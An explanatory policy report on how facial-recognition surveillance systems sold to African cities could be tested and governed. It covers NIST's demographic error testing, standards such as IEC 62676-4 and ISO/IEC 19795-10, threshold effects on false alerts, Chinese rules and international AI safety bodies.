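Two other Geneva bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also write standards. ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* names the IEC committee responsible for video surveillance systems. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as Ghana's or Zambia's, with one vote each. A joint ISO/IEC draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A single country can't block a draft, though it can at ITU under the traditional process. Like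 ITU's standards, ISO and IEC standards are voluntary.

Some of these standards are more useful to a police buyer than ITU's. The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4, a guide to planning camera systems, recommends 250 pixels for every metre of the scene if an operator has to identify a stranger, and 125 if the operator only has to recognise someone familiar. A high-definition picture is typically 1,920 pixels wide:

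1,920 ÷ 250 = 7.7 metres

A camera that covers the full width of a main road in Accra therefore probably falls short of the level for identifying strangers. Those levels are meant for people viewing the footage, and face-matching software may need more or fewer pixels. ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, describes how to measure whether a biometric system, such as face-matching software, makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. A tender could require a test report that follows this standard, which otherwise has no effect on the systems cities install.

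### How NIST tests facial recognition

Most published figures on face recognition errors by race come from NIST, the US standards agency. Companies send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the companies have never seen. To test searches against a list, NIST builds a gallery of a chosen number of photographs and searches it with new photographs of people who are in it. The miss rate, as NIST explains in slides on the method, is the share of these searches that fail to return the right person with a score above the threshold. NIST also searches with photographs of people who are not in the gallery. Any match is then wrong, and the share of these searches that return one is the false positive rate.

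The large study of race appeared in December 2019 and used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to NIST. In one part, the testers compared 195 billion pairs of photographs of people from different regions of the world, including West and East Africa. They set each algorithm's threshold on a separate collection of American police mugshots, at the score where it wrongly matched 3 in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. They then applied the same threshold to every region, according to NIST.

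NIST found that false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. The rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Misses differed much less, usually by a factor below three. Many algorithms showed this pattern but some did not, and NIST expected the gaps to be smaller in the most accurate ones. Explore AI Ethics (2019), summarising the study, notes that several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. That suggests the photographs used for training matter a great deal, which explains why CloudWalk wanted photographs from Zimbabwe.

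Error rates for West and East African faces depend on the algorithm and the threshold, so there is no single current figure. Vendors have replaced most of the software from 2019, so those factors are not a reliable guide to systems on sale now. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a newer table, last updated in March 2025, that summarizes how each algorithm's errors vary by age, sex and race. A ministry can ask a bidder for the exact name and version of its software and look it up there.

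More recent evidence shows smaller gaps, at least for one product. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), published in November, tested software on computer-generated faces of 4,991 people in simulated video. One system wrongly matched Afro-Caribbean and Indonesian faces 2 to 2.5 times as often as the average for all groups. The study also examined the likelihood ratio, which forensic experts use in court to express how much more probable a similarity score is if two images show the same person than if they don't. A single calibration for all groups overstated the evidence for Afro-Caribbean faces on camera stills and understated it for European ones. Generated faces avoid putting real people's privacy at risk, but results from them need checking against real faces, as this study did. Results for Afro-Caribbean faces are also only a rough guide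 to how software performs on Ghanaians or Zambians.

### The threshold that arrives with the software

In London, unequal error rates mean the police wrongly stop some residents more often than others. Nearly everyone in Kumasi is West African, so if the vendor set the threshold on European or Chinese faces, the system will produce far more false alerts across the whole city than the vendor's figures imply.

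In the invented city from earlier, cameras capture 500,000 faces a day, the watch-list has 10,000 names, and the software catches 40 wanted people. The vendor has measured a one-in-ten-million chance that the software wrongly matches two strangers. The table shows how many false matches result if the true chance is higher for the city's population and the police don't change the threshold.

| True chance compared with the vendor's figure | False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
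|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% | 500 | 7.4% |
| 2.5 times higher | 0.25% | 1,250 | 3.1% |
| 10 times higher | 1% | 5,000 | 0.8% |
| 100 times higher | 9.5% | 47,600 | 0.08% |

(The last row is slightly below 10% because one passer-by can match several names on the list and still cause a single alert.)

The police can correct this by raising the threshold, but only if they know that the vendor's figure is wrong for their city, and the software doesn't show this.

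### Whether any African buyer has asked for a test

Roberts found that none of the 11 governments tries to measure whether its system works, so a proper accuracy test is unlikely in those countries. A contract might still require one, but most of the contracts are secret.

NIST's results can't fill the gap entirely. NIST sets no pass mark and has no authority over foreign buyers. It tests software on stored images, which don't reproduce the dust, darkness and odd camera angles of a particular street. The version a company installs in Lusaka may also differ from the one it sent to NIST.

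A local test would be fairly cheap, and computer-generated faces would make it easier. A ministry could load a watch-list of 10,000 generated West African faces and run it on the installed cameras for a day. Because the faces belong to nobody, every alert would be false. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 500,000 passers-by, the test would produce about 500 alerts, enough to estimate the false-alert rate to within about 9% of its value. To measure misses, 200 police officers could volunteer their photographs and walk past the cameras at agreed times. The ministry would first have to check that the software treats generated faces as it treats real ones, for example by comparing both on a few hundred volunteers.

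Good test results don't prevent misuse. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, and most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin became a suspect because of a grainy photograph. American police have had NIST's test results for years, so the gap was in the rules on what officers may do with a poor picture and a plausible match.

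### China's own rules

China tightened its domestic rules on 1 April 2025, when a State Council regulation on public-security video systems took effect. It forbids cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories and changing rooms, and requires operators of cameras in public places to register them with the police and put up signs. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete it once it has served its purpose.

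Rules on facial recognition followed on 1 June, from the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security. Anyone using the technology must have a specific purpose and a real need for it, and must assess its effect on people beforehand. Organisations that store the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the regulator. Organisations must also normally offer another way to prove identity. The rules exempt research and algorithm training, and the police keep wide powers under other laws.

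These Chinese rules do not bind systems in Accra or Lusaka, so a Huawei engineer who sets up a command centre in Kumasi breaks none of them by leaving out the signs, the assessment and the deletion date. Ghana appears to have no published retention rule, which suggests that Chinese suppliers do not carry their country's written law abroad. An African parliament could copy these provisions, as others have copied European ones, but the 30-day retention period is a minimum, which suits detectives looking for footage more than the people filmed.

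### The AI safety bodies

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada then set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI. Several have since changed their names to include "security".

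In November 2024, ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya is the only African member, and it joined without having an institute. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa. The network's joint exercises have tested language models and AI agents in languages including Kiswahili, which benefits Kenyans who use such models, but the exercises have not covered police cameras. In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

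In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two new bodies, a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Its mandate excludes military uses but not police surveillance, so the panel could assess safe-city systems if its members chose to, though a ministry would be free to ignore the assessment.

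In July 2025 China proposed its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it partly as a way to help developing countries share in the technology. Neither the proposal nor the action plan published with it set conditions for exported surveillance systems. For technical standards, the plan pointed to ITU, ISO and IEC, where Chinese companies are already well represented.

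The African Union is the forum where African governments set the agenda themselves. Its AI strategy is non-binding, though Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, think it could be the basis for a binding regional agreement. Implementation has been limited so far. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states in their data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

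### Why cameras fall between them

Part of the explanation is how governments decide which AI to worry about. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that US security policy has treated the computing power used to train a model as a measure of its danger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and described the models it covered as having at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns. A typical face-matching network has tens of millions, roughly a thousand times fewer, so it would not reach a threshold of that kind however many people it was used to monitor. Gupta and Reddie say this approach misses dangers that include surveillance tools exported to Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America.

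Iluobe and Selvan divide AI risks into "proximate" ones, such as disinformation and the misuse of surveillance, and "structural" ones, such as AI systems with harmful goals or the concentration of power in a few companies. They argue that national regulation can in principle handle proximate risks, while structural risks need international rules. The division is reasonable, but it leaves police cameras to national regulators, and in several African countries the law exempts the police from those regulators.

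Even campaigners for African AI safety give surveillance cameras lower priority. Segun and colleagues list facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda first among the risks. They propose an African safety institute, public education, a yearly African Union forum and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. The language tests are for chatbots, and the plan includes no test for cameras. They also call for protecting the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, which would cover someone whom a camera wrongly flags.

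The engineers who discuss surveillance at ITU every year treat it as a matter of functions and formats. The people who know most about cameras seldom attend the same meetings as those who know most about harm.

### What a tender could borrow

One fair defense of these bodies is that they are young. The UN panel is little more than a year old, and ITU took three and a half years to abandon one draft. The safety institutes began with the models that worried their governments most and are free to add others. Kenya, which has 2,000 cameras in its cities and is a member of the network, would be a natural country to propose the additions.

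A ministry can, on its own, make a voluntary standard binding on suppliers by requiring it in a tender. Legislation can do the same, but it needs technical detail. Okolo and Raji describe a Nigerian AI bill that provides for risk assessment but has no risk levels or technical specifications, so an inspector would have to enforce it with nothing to measure.

Blantyre's pilot is small enough to try this on. The first phase has number-plate readers and no facial recognition, so MACRA could have someone record 1,000 plates by day and 1,000 by night, compare them with the software's readings, and withhold the last payment until the error rate fell below an agreed limit. If MACRA added facial recognition later, the contract could require a report under ISO/IEC 19795-10 and a test with generated faces on the installed cameras, repeated after every software update. The vendor would supply the version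 number, and the published result would include the threshold and the length of the watch-list. Since MACRA would be both the buyer and the data protection regulator, a university or the public auditor should do the counting.
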